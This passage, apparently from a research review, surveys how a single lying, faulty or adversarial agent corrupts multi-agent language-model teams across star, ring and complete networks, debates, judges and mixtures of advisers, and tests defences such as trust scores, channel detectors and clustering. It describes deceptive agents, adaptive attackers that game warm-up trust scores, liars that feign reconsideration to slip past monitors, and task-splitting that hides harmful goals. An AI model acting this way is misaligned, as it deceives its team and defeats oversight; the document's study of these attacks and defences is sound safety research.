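By this count, a bad agent at the centre has 81 times the influence of one at the edge, because every agent at the edge hears only from the centre. A bad agent has equal influence in the complete graph and the ring, but only if persuasion is proportional to the share of messages that are false. The complete graph is worse if one plausible message is enough to persuade a reader, since a bad agent there has more readers, and the ring is worse if readers are persuaded only when much of what they read is false. The count also covers only one round, so it leaves out the later agents in a chain, all of whom a false claim can go on to corrupt. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026)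 treats the star and the complete graph as two extremes in a mathematical model of opinions that change over many rounds.

Experiments support the expected difference between central and edge agents. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety of agent networks with different topologies and reported that star graphs were more susceptible to attack. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), hallucinations from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from edge agents often went no further. True evidence also spread better from central agents.

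The cleanest of these tests gave every agent the same role, so role could not explain differences in damage. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) had agents from the Qwen and Gemma model families make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a patient would return to hospital. All agents saw the same information. The experimenters ran each network once normally and once with a chosen agent's answer replaced by a biased one, then counted how many later decisions differed. In a star network, replacing the central agent's answer changed more decisions than replacing an outer agent's.

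Models that change their decisions do not always move towards the false answer. Chataigner and colleagues found that some models adopted the injected bias, some moved away from it, and some changed their decisions in no consistent direction.

### The claim that position matters little

By contrast, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that language-model teams remained reliable even with bad agents in critical positions. The appendix they cite for details lists placements such as the root of a tree and the middle of a chain but gives no results for them.

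Zheng and colleagues' main results include one comparison of positions, which shows a large effect. They connected seven agents in a star network, six running on GPT-3.5 and one on the stronger GPT-4o-mini. They call the weaker agents malicious, but nobody told those agents to mislead anyone, so they are faulty agents. Because six of the seven agents are faulty, the experiment in effect tests where to put the one strong agent.

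The strong agent's position mattered somewhat in arithmetic and much more on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. In arithmetic, 87% of the agents' final answers were right with the strong agent at the centre and 74% with it at the edge. On the dangerous-sounding questions, the figures were 94% and 34%. The team's joint answer was right on nine of these ten questions with the strong agent at the centre, but on only one with it at the edge.

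Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task and chose them to separate the two models, so the exact sizes of these effects mean little. In arithmetic, the team's joint score differed by only one question, nine right against eight. The weak agents also started with most of the arithmetic right, which left less for the centre to spoil. The other task does not support the conclusion that position hardly matters, though that would be a reasonable reading of the arithmetic results alone.

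### Dense and sparse networks

Adding links gives a false claim more readers but also gives each reader more messages to compare it with. Studies disagree about which effect is stronger. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, false claims spread least in rings, further in complete graphs, and furthest in scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most agents have few. By contrast, Chataigner and colleagues found the most changed decisions in rings and chains, and fewer in complete graphs and other well-connected networks.

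The two studies measured different things. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* measured how widely false claims spread between agents. A ring slows this spread because each agent has only two neighbours. Chataigner and colleagues measured how often agents changed their decisions, averaged over those an injected answer could influence. An agent with one or two sources has little other information to weigh against a biased answer, so it may change its decision more often even though the answer reaches fewer agents at first. Differences in models and tasks may also have contributed to the different results.

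More links clearly help when errors are random. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, had teams answer questions over three rounds and then vote. In each round, every agent had the same probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, their measure of resilience is

R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp,

which is the share of normal accuracy that the team keeps, averaged over every error rate from 0 to 100%. Across 30 random networks tested on chess moves, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links.

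On hard mathematics problems, the best design with 20 agents and 60 links scored 0.853. A team whose members all answer at random gets almost nothing right, so this score means the team kept about 94% of its normal accuracy on average at error rates between 20% and 80%. The team can stay this accurate because random answers, unlike those of coordinated liars, rarely agree.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the arrangement of links matters. In one comparison with equal numbers of agents and links and identical prompts, a hierarchical network was more resilient than a centralised one. They also trained a model to design resilient networks, and in the example they show, it gave every agent the same number of links. A rival method, G-Designer, grouped several agents around one hub and left others with no links. With ten agents and ten links, it scored 0.490, against 0.813 for *ResMAS*. The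 network does not account for the whole gap, because the *ResMAS* prompts warned agents about misleading information, while the G-Designer prompts were only a short request to solve the problem.

### Which channels to protect

An operator who knows where a false message would do the most harm can concentrate checks there. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) corrupted individual channels across eight team topologies, three fields of work and five open-weight models. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct result into a wrong one. On average, a fifth of the channels accounted for more than half of all successful attacks.

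Li and colleagues then ranked channels without using any attack results. Their score combines six measures taken from the graph with two obtained by running the team on ordinary tasks. A channel scores higher if many shortest routes use it or if messages have no short way around it. It also scores higher if accuracy falls when they remove the channel or replace its messages with filler. They also tested closeness to the final decision but left it out because it added too little to justify the extra work.

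In customer-service teams, the top tenth of channels in this ranking covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels chosen at random. When a fifth of the channels had an automatic detector, placement by the ranking prevented 32.2% of attacks and random placement prevented 14.0%. Ranked placement also blocked more legitimate work, leaving accuracy on ordinary tasks at 93.3% instead of 97.4%. About two-thirds of attacks still succeeded, so the ranking helps in placing a limited number of detectors but is not a full defence.

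MESA gives a channel a lower risk score if the agents at its ends have many links. This is compatible with the finding that hubs are dangerous, because MESA scores single channels rather than agents. An attacker who controls one channel reaches one reader, who may have other sources to check against, while an attacker who controls a hub corrupts all its outgoing channels at once. A hub can therefore be the most damaging agent to have compromised even if no single channel from it matters much.

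### Structure and malicious users

Structure also affects whether agents notice that they are helping with something harmful. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested teams in 13 arrangements by giving them harmful requests, and showed how dividing work among agents can hide its purpose from them. The attacker was the user and every team member was honest, so the study did not directly test bad agents inside a team.

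The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents completed. Each team had four specialists. The star had a central orchestrator, the agents in the chain acted in a fixed order, and all agents in the mesh communicated directly with each other.

| | Web browsing | Writing code | Using a desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
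| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the riskiest team for browsing and the safest for the other two kinds of work. Hagag and colleagues suggest that browsing specialists in a star receive only small instructions, such as clicking a button, and cannot see the harmful goal, while agents in a mesh see the whole request and can refuse it. In the coding chain, a harmful request becomes a design before it reaches the programmer, so it looks like an ordinary specification. The desktop figures are less certain because they come from only 44 harmful tasks, and the chain's rise over the single agent was from two tasks to seven.

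The division of roles mattered as much as the topology. An orchestrator with one worker completed 5% of the harmful browsing tasks, half the single agent's rate, but an orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%. The specialists were also slightly better than the single agent at ordinary browsing, so a developer who tested only performance would miss the increase in harmful completions.

Stronger safety training removed most of this effect. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browsing tasks under any division of roles, and none of the coding tasks. On desktop tasks, however, even strong models became more vulnerable when an orchestrator delegated the work. A malicious orchestrator could presumably split up a harmful task in the same way as an honest one that didn't recognise the harm, but Hagag and colleagues did not test that.

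### Why the results conflict

A graph shows which agents can message each other, but not how the messages change on the way. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a message's route separately from the effect of changes to the message. An agent had to decide whether to take a protected action, such as paying an expense claim, after receiving a sometimes false message that the action had been approved. When the route changed but the final wording stayed identical, none of 27 comparisons across four models showed a large effect, defined as a reliable difference of at least ten points.

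When agents along the route could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons met that standard, but no effect appeared in more than two models. In one setting, switching from one route to another lowered the rate of wrongly executed actions by 33 points with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 5, but raised it by 7 points with Llama 4 Maverick and made no difference with Nemotron 3 Super. A topology that is safer with one model may therefore be no safer with another, and two studies that use different models can reach different results and both be correct.

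The damage also depends on the task. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one corrupt agent lowered teams' scores by an average of 22.6 points on code, 9.9 on arithmetic, 5.4 on text comparison and 4.7 on translation. Network position should matter least when agents can check each other's claims themselves, which may be why it made less difference on Zheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems than on their dangerous-sounding questions. It should matter most when an agent depends on one colleague for evidence, as in a chain or at the edge of a star.

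Some of the disagreement also comes from what researchers measure. Chataigner and colleagues found that many changes in individual agents' decisions did not change the team's combined answer. Even when the team's answers changed, accuracy could stay the same because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. A study that reports only team accuracy can therefore show little effect of network position even when a badly placed agent has changed many other agents' decisions.

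## A mathematical model of one stubborn agent's influence

Researchers have found that a liar does more damage at the hub of a star network than at its edge, but their figures apply only to the teams they tested. A mathematical model can extend such results to other teams. It can also separate the effect of who hears the liar from the effect of how easily the listeners change their minds, which experiments tend to mix.

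Researchers have borrowed a model from sociology to study one stubborn agent's influence. Friedkin and Johnsen introduced it in the 1990s to describe how people in a group revise their opinions. Unlike many models of opinion, it has support from experiments on small and medium-sized groups, as Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) note in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*.

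### The update rule

Each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1, such as its confidence in the correct answer. In every round, it mixes the average of its neighbours' opinions with the opinion it started with:

xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ × (average of the neighbours' opinions in round t) + (1 − sᵢ) × xᵢ(0).

The weight sᵢ is the agent's susceptibility. An agent with s = 1 ignores its starting opinion and averages the opinions it hears, a special case known as the DeGroot model. An agent with s = 0 never changes its opinion, such as a liar who repeats one claim whatever the others reply.

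Agents may also trust some neighbours more than others. Let W be a matrix whose entry wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that agent i gives to agent j, so that each row adds up to 1, and let S be the diagonal matrix of susceptibilities. The rule becomes x(t + 1) = SWx(t) + (I − S)x(0), and opinions stop changing at the fixed point

x* = (I − SW)⁻¹(I − S)x(0).

The agents' opinions are certain to settle if every agent either has some attachment to its starting opinion or hears, directly or through others, from an agent that does. Each final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, so no agent can end up outside their range.

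### One liar among five

Suppose four honest agents start at 1, fully confident in the right answer, and a liar stays at 0. If all five hear each other, each honest agent has three honest neighbours and the liar, so the average it hears is ¾x. With s = 0.8, the fixed point satisfies x = 0.8 × ¾x + 0.2, which gives x = 0.5. The honest agents approach 0.5 gradually, moving to 0.80, 0.68 and 0.61 in the first three rounds.

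If the liar is the hub of a star, the honest agents hear only the liar and fall to 0.2 in one round. If the liar is at the edge, the honest hub (h) hears the liar and three honest agents (l), who hear only the hub. Solving h = 0.6l + 0.2 and l = 0.8h + 0.2 gives h ≈ 0.62 and l ≈ 0.69.

| Liar's place | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hub of a star | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
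| Edge of a star | hub 0.85, others 0.92 | hub 0.62, others 0.69 | 0 |

With s = 1, the liar wins from any position because it is the only agent still attached to an opinion, but this may take time. In the complete graph, the honest agents lose a quarter of their remaining confidence each round, so their confidence is still 0.42 after three rounds.

Low susceptibility protects the group from a liar, but it also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. Suppose an honest agent replaces the liar, starts at 0 by mistake, and is as open to persuasion as the rest. In the complete graph with s = 0.8, the other agents raise it to 0.67, so it now favours the right answer. With s = 0.5, it reaches only 0.44 and still favours the wrong answer.

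### When one agent dominates

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, by Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, applies this model to language-model teams. In idw's press release on the work, *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini explains that the attacker does not take control of any other agent and only keeps arguing through the regular channels.

They split resistance to persuasion into two parts. An agent gives weight γ to its starting opinion, and of the remainder it gives a share α to its own latest opinion and the rest to its neighbours. At the fixed point, these two numbers combine into one,

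ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α),

which does the job of s in the simpler equation. If γ is zero, ψ equals 1 for any α below 1. An agent that is slow to change its mind but has no lasting attachment to its first answer therefore only postpones the takeover.

Under the model's definition, the attacker dominates when its starting opinion makes up more than half of the group's average final opinion. In a team of five with equal trust, this requires ψ to exceed 0.375 for an attacker at the hub of a star, about 0.71 in a complete graph, and about 0.83 at the edge of a star. The average includes the attacker's own opinion, which makes up a fifth of the total in a team this small before the attacker persuades anyone.

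Abedini and colleagues derive three remedies from the formulas: adding honest agents, making them less susceptible, and reducing their trust in the attacker. How well the first works depends heavily on the attacker's position. In a complete graph with s = 0.8, going from five agents to twenty raises the honest agents' final opinion from 0.50 to 0.83. When the attacker is the hub, their final opinion stays at 0.2 regardless of team size. Adding agents also doesn't help in the complete graph if the attacker is striking enough to keep a quarter of everyone's attention as the team grows.

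### How well the model fits language models

Abedini and colleagues tested the theory with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B. Each team had four, six or eight agents, including one attacker, connected in a star or a complete graph. The teams discussed 100 everyday-reasoning questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 questions from ToolBench, in which they chose a software tool from five names. The attacker defended a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view. Every agent reported a probability for each option in an opening round and in each of ten discussion rounds. The researchers then fitted the equation to these probabilities.

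R², the share of the variation in the agents' beliefs that the equation accounts for, averaged between 0.85 and 0.98, depending on the language model and task. Fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, the equation predicted the last three with an R² between 0.77 and 0.97. The fit was worst both times for Ministral, the smallest of the six models.

The attacker's positions also ranked as predicted. Abedini and colleagues took questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker, and counted how often an honest agent began with the right answer and finished with a wrong one. In teams of six, this happened in 65% of cases with the attacker at the hub, 33% in the complete graph and 24% with the attacker at the edge.

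The high R² values are less impressive than they look. Opinions in these discussions usually settled within ten rounds, and after that a forecast of no further change does well. The prompts also prescribed some of the behaviour that the equation describes. They told highly agreeable agents to shift their beliefs by 70–80% towards a colleague who gave any reasoning, and moderately agreeable ones to shift by 30–40% if a colleague exposed a real flaw.

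Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, avoided the first problem by scoring the changes from one round to the next. Three agents in a ring diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms, with no instructions about how far to shift their opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen equation accounted for 30% to 37% of the variation in changes in the runs used to fit it, and for 4% to 12% in other runs. Each run had just five rounds of revision, so any such estimate is noisy.

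Other results are mixed. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that group discussions were largely consistent with the equation, except among agents running on Mistral Large. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026), 30 agents argued about climate change, vaccines and gun control. The equation predicted new runs no better than plain averaging, and the fitted weight on an agent's starting opinion never exceeded 0.04. The model's ranking of positions is therefore better supported than the specific numbers it produces.

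### A defence based on trust scores

Abedini and colleagues turned the third remedy, less trust in the attacker, into a defence. The team's owner gives the agents some questions with known answers and scores each agent on the answer it gives before reading the others' answers. The owner then writes the scores next to the agents' messages and tells the agents to follow those with the highest scores, even against a majority.

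In the warm-up version, the agents answer ten questions before the real ones, and each agent's trust score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. In the sparse version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. A third version starts with the warm-up and continues with sparse updates.

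The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over positions and tasks. The adaptive attacker knows which questions belong to the warm-up, answers those correctly, and lies afterwards.

| | No defence | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Both, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
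| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The defence worked well against an attacker that always lies, except in the sparse version with MiniMax. Fixed trust scores did far worse than no defence against the adaptive attacker, because the honest agents were told to believe whoever ranked highest. Continuing to update the scores repaired much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no trust scores. The adaptive attack is close to a worst case, since an attacker would rarely know exactly which questions count as the warm-up. The defence also needs questions whose answers the owner already knows, and they have to be similar to the ones the attacker wants to lie about.

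### What the model leaves out

The equation depends on how far apart opinions are, but not on the arguments for them. In one of Abedini and colleagues' ToolBench discussions, all five honest agents first chose the tool "SMS_v2" to send a text message. The attacker, at the edge of a star network, claimed that this name was a decoy and "petFood" was the system's internal name for the messaging tool. One round later, the hub gave petFood a probability of 80%, and by the next round every agent had chosen it. If the hub had trusted its five neighbours equally, one liar could have raised its belief by at most 20 percentage points in a round. The equation can be fitted to such a jump by giving the liar a very large trust weight, but nobody could have known that weight before reading the argument.

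Teams also have to choose an answer, and an average does not show when a team will switch its choice. In the example of five agents, a liar in a complete graph with s = 0.5 lowers everyone's confidence to 0.8 but changes no votes. Less confident agents switch sooner. An agent that starts with 70% confidence in the right answer and 10% in the lie will switch once the liar's share of its final opinion exceeds 37.5%.

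Agents may also follow a majority more strongly than averaging allows. The equation predicts that more agreeable agents are easier to fool, but in complete graphs, attacks succeeded about 3% of the time on highly agreeable GPT-5 mini agents and about 16% of the time on moderately agreeable ones. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same reversal. The highly agreeable agents probably did better because their prompt told them to defer when several colleagues agreed, and the honest majority was right. When the attacker was the hub and the only agent they heard from, highly agreeable agents were the easiest to fool.

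The standard equation keeps trust and stubbornness constant. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, a follow-up from the same research group, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) found that the fitted values vary from question to question, with agents that are more confident than the others gaining influence. The groups of agents also reached consensus more often than the equation predicts. An estimate of a team's weak points from one set of questions may therefore not apply to another.

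Language models have built-in views, which may differ from the opinions they start a discussion with. When Probine and colleagues added a constant pull towards a view typical of the language model and topic, the error in the predicted average opinion fell by up to 88%. Pokharel and Dantu found a related effect in Llama-3.1-70B. In 77% of its runs, at least one agent's confidence in the right diagnosis rose more than ten points above the highest starting value of any agent, which cannot happen under the Friedkin–Johnsen equation. The same happened in about a quarter of runs with the other two language models they tested. Such a pull would hinder a liar when the built-in view is correct and help the liar when it is wrong.

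Agents can also distort opinions as they pass them on. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that each language model distorts them in its own way. When agents had no attachment to their starting opinions, these distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Attachment to starting opinions offset most of the distortion.

Finally, a real liar doesn't have to look stubborn. It can start with the right answer, pretend to reconsider, and switch to the lie a few rounds later. In the five-agent example, this only delays its influence, because the honest agents' final opinions depend on the liar's final opinion and not its first one. A monitor looking for an agent that never changes its answer would miss this liar, and so would the trust scores described above, which count only the answer an agent gives before the discussion starts.

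## One liar in a debate

In a group of three, a liar has one vote, and two honest agents who agree can outvote it. It has more influence through the discussion, because the other agents read its message before casting their final votes. If it persuades one of them, the wrong answer has a majority. The Friedkin–Johnsen equation describes how far opinions move on average but not which arguments will move them, so researchers have had to run debates to measure a liar's effect.

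### Two measures of persuasion

Amayuelas and colleagues measure persuasion by the change in majority accuracy and in agreement with the adversary between the first round and the last. Neither measure is enough on its own. Accuracy can fall because honest agents talk each other out of right answers, which also happens when nobody is lying. Agreement can rise without making the group less accurate if the agents who join the adversary were already wrong. It also rises if the adversary adopts the others' answer.

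### The 2024 experiments

Amayuelas and colleagues ran three-round debates among three agents, all on the same model, and assigned one agent a wrong answer to defend. They drew 100 questions from each of four sets and ran every debate five times. The sets were MMLU, TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), and SCALR (US Supreme Court cases). Each cell below gives the change in majority accuracy, then the change in agreement, in percentage points.

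| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | SCALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −29.6 / +27.5 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 / +32.9 | −25.4 / +39.1 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 / +17.7 | −23.2 / +20.0 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 / +19.4 | −8.6 / +9.8 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 / −10.4 | −6.0 / −10.0 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |

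These changes exclude the harm the adversary's vote had already done in the first round. Final accuracy was between 10 and almost 40 points lower than in debates among three honest agents.

With the first four models, accuracy fell and agreement with the adversary rose on every set, as one would expect from persuasion. In GPT-4o groups, agreement fell on all four sets. Discussion made the majority more accurate on two of them, but accuracy dropped by about six points on the other two, MMLU and MedMCQA, possibly because the adversary gave the right answer in the first round, against its instructions, and switched to the assigned one after the program reminded it. That switch would both lower agreement and remove a correct vote.

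All three agents ran on the same model, so the results cannot show whether GPT-4o was hard to persuade or bad at lying. GPT-4o did more harm than GPT-3.5 in the coding and arithmetic teams that Huang and colleagues sabotaged. But the saboteur in those teams was often the only agent doing its part of the work, whereas every debater here had already worked out its own answer.

### Better arguments, larger groups and warnings

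Amayuelas and colleagues then tried to make the adversary more convincing. In a method called best-of-N, the adversary writes several arguments, a second model scores each against a stock argument for the right answer, and the adversary sends the highest-scoring one. This lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by another seven or eight points for both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 groups. But agreement with the GPT-3.5 adversary rose by only 30 points, compared with 40 before. The chosen arguments apparently drew more honest agents away from the right answer without persuading more of them to adopt the adversary's answer.

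Giving the adversary text from web pages related to each question changed accuracy by only about two points in either direction, but in GPT-4o groups it turned a 10-point fall in agreement into a 2.5-point rise.

Longer debates gave no protection. Three agents debating TruthfulQA questions for up to nine rounds did not recover, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer kept it. Increasing the number of agents from two to six raised accuracy, as expected when a single wrong vote counts for less, but the votes still got worse from round to round by a similar amount. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* reports a greater benefit from larger groups, with attacks generally succeeding less often in them.

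The simplest defence was a line in the prompt telling the honest agents that one of the others might be an adversary. It helped with most models but not all, and Amayuelas and colleagues judged it insufficient. Becker and colleagues instead tested a one-sentence warning that the extra text in the prompt might be unreliable. With one misinformed agent among three, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on some tasks and had no measurable effect on others. Such a warning can make an honest agent doubt a false passage, but it does not deter a lying agent.

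### Debates with newer models

Later experiments find the same weakness in some models and very little of it in others. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) ran five-round debates among three agents, one of them told to commit to a plausible wrong answer. They measured a flip rate, which is how often at least one honest agent finished wrong on questions that all the honest agents had answered correctly at first.

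| Honest agents and task | No liar | One liar on the same model | One liar, and gpt-oss-120b replaces an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

GPT-4.1's near-identical rates in mathematics resulted from two effects that cancelled out. In some debates, the liar held the honest agents to its wrong answer. In others, it kept them from changing a right answer to a wrong one, which they often did without the liar. The same number of honest agents finished with the correct answer in both conditions.

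The last column may show that a different kind of model protects the group, as Nilayam and colleagues conclude, but a stronger Llama model might have protected it just as well. The flip rate in that column counts gpt-oss-120b as one of the two honest agents, and gpt-oss-120b seems to be much better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-70B. In groups with no liar, swapping it in raised the honest agents' final accuracy from 42% to 71%. When gpt-oss-120b was itself the liar, final accuracy fell to 22%.

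Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, tested groups of five agents that could look up documents. A sixth model, the orchestrator, read their final answers and chose one. The study counted only questions the group answered correctly when nobody interfered. One GPT-4o liar made the group answer 14.8% of these wrong under one prompt and 7.5% under another, a difference of about four questions.

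Persuasion played little part in this. Across all the group sizes and kinds of lying tested, at most 3.3% of honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The orchestrator made most of the errors. In one example, three colluding liars said "Endgame" when the answer was "Avatar". Both honest agents first answered "Avatar", but one then called the question inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous, and the orchestrator returned "Endgame".

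With three liars out of five, a majority vote would have been wrong nearly every time. The orchestrator erred on 28.3% of the questions with GPT-4o, 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. All the agents in each group ran on the same model, so the error rate fell even though the liars improved too. This is good evidence that recent models resist prompted lies about facts they can look up. But in *Persuasion from Within*, a single agent trained to lie cut majority accuracy from 69.1% to 25.6%.

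### A liar among advisers

In a mixture of agents, models pass drafts forward in layers instead of arguing back and forth, and a last model, the aggregator, writes the answer. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studies a mixture with two layers of three models each, followed by an aggregator. It uses AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open questions on which a judge model compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4.

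Llama-3.1-70B won 38.1% of these comparisons on its own and 49.2% as the aggregator of an honest mixture. When one member of the second layer argued for the opposite conclusion and invented evidence for it, the figure dropped to 37.9%, eliminating the entire gain from having six advisers.

That adviser ran on Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model in the mixture. Making it deceptive instead of honest lowered the score by 11.3 points, compared with 4.5 and 7.0 points for two smaller models in the same role. Some of the difference must come from losing a better honest adviser, but the result also suggests that a deceptive adviser does more damage when it is more capable. A larger aggregator did not reduce the damage.

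Wolf and colleagues saw a steeper fall in accuracy on a reading test. The aggregator had to answer questions about a story it could not see, and each adviser had only part of the text. Mixtral-8x22B got 92.8% right with honest advisers and 44.3% when one adviser argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. It got 37.9% by guessing from the question alone.

This is close to a worst case. The honest advisers had the correct answer in their instructions, so 92.8% measures how well they passed it on rather than how well they read the story. When all the advisers had the full story and Llama-3.1-70B was the aggregator, one such liar lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%. In the same setup, an adviser that argued for a wrong answer without attacking the right one lowered accuracy to 96.4%.

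In the tests with divided stories, deleting the liar's message raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points, even though this also removed the liar's part of the story, so missing evidence does not explain the damage. Wolf and colleagues built a defence on this finding. A program sorts the second layer's messages into two groups by similarity of meaning and discards the smaller group. Accuracy on the reading test rose from 44% to 82%, and the AlpacaEval score recovered completely. The method relies on liars being in the minority, so it would discard the truth if two of the three advisers told the same lie.

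### When the group improves the bad agent

Honest agents can also influence the bad one. In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) paired models with opposite instructions and gave them 100 prompts written to provoke harmful replies. Some models were jailbroken, meaning a prompt or extra training had led them to ignore their safety training. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be offensive.

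A jailbroken Llama 2 model's score fell from 0.62 to 0.43 after two rounds of discussion with a harmless Llama 2 model. It fell only to 0.53 when the model reviewed its own answers twice or held discussions with another jailbroken copy, so roughly half of the improvement came from the partner being harmless.

The harmless partner's score worsened from 0.28 to 0.36. In a pair running on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model with weaker safety training, both agents got worse. The score of the agent with neutral instructions rose from 0.20 to 0.67 after it talked to a harmful one, whose score rose from 0.67 to 0.83.

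Chern and colleagues' jailbroken agents have lost some of their restraint but have no particular answer to defend, so another agent's refusal can restore that restraint. The liar in Amayuelas and colleagues' debates receives its assigned answer again every round and has no comparable restraint to return to.

### When a judge decides

When a judge decides a debate, a liar has to persuade only the judge. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave a judge two short answers to each TruthfulQA question, a true one from one advocate and a false one from the other. They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and in each debate the same model played both advocates and the judge. Neither advocate could reply to the other.

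Their persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the false answer. Since a confident mistake is more dangerous than a hesitant one, they also weight each verdict by the judge's confidence c:

weighted rate = (sum of c over the wrong verdicts) / (sum of c over all verdicts).

Here c is the judge's stated confidence multiplied by the probability the model assigns internally to its choice. A judge that rates its confidence 4 out of 5 and assigns a probability of 0.92 has c = 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge is wrong on three questions out of ten. If c is 0.9 for its errors and 0.5 for its correct verdicts, the weighted rate is 2.7 / 6.2 = 44%. If c is 0.5 for its errors and 0.9 for its correct verdicts, the rate is 1.5 / 7.8 = 19%.

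Most models did best when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers leave out details a judge needs, and that longer ones give the false advocate more room for rhetoric. Most judges did worse on ordinary questions than on those written to be tricky.

The contest was uneven because the instructions told the truthful advocate to be neutral and concise, and the liar to be emotional and never admit doubt. The override rate also counts every wrong verdict as successful persuasion, including those the judge would have reached without hearing anyone. The study shows that small models often mistake a forceful style for evidence, but it reveals little about how a judge responds when both sides are equally forceful. Debate can also be used to deceive. In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had models argue with each other to produce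 misleading passages, which fooled fact-checking models more often than earlier attacks did.

### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

If debate lets a liar sway the other agents, a group could instead vote on its first answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods in groups of five honest agents on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for one agent, 73.8% after two rounds of debate, and 76.9% for a vote without debate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%. Five rounds of debate did worse than two with both models.

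With Qwen, voting's entire lead over debate comes from the simple arithmetic set, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. It is fair to call the two methods tied for that model, so debate's extra computation brought no benefit.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief p in the right answer is that answer's share of the total, and it gives the right answer with probability p. After each round, it adds one count for every answer it reads, including its own. Suppose five agents each start with three counts for the right answer and two for others, so p = 0.6. On average, three of the five answers they read are right, and the expected belief after one round is (3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6 again. In general,

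E[p(t) | beliefs after round t − 1] = p(t − 1).

A process with this property is called a martingale. Individual debates may move towards the truth or away from it, but the average movement is zero.

Even so, debate can make a majority vote less accurate. If five agents answer a two-option question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the majority is right only 60% of the time. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found this loss of independence in real debates. The debates raised accuracy slightly but also produced more unanimous errors.

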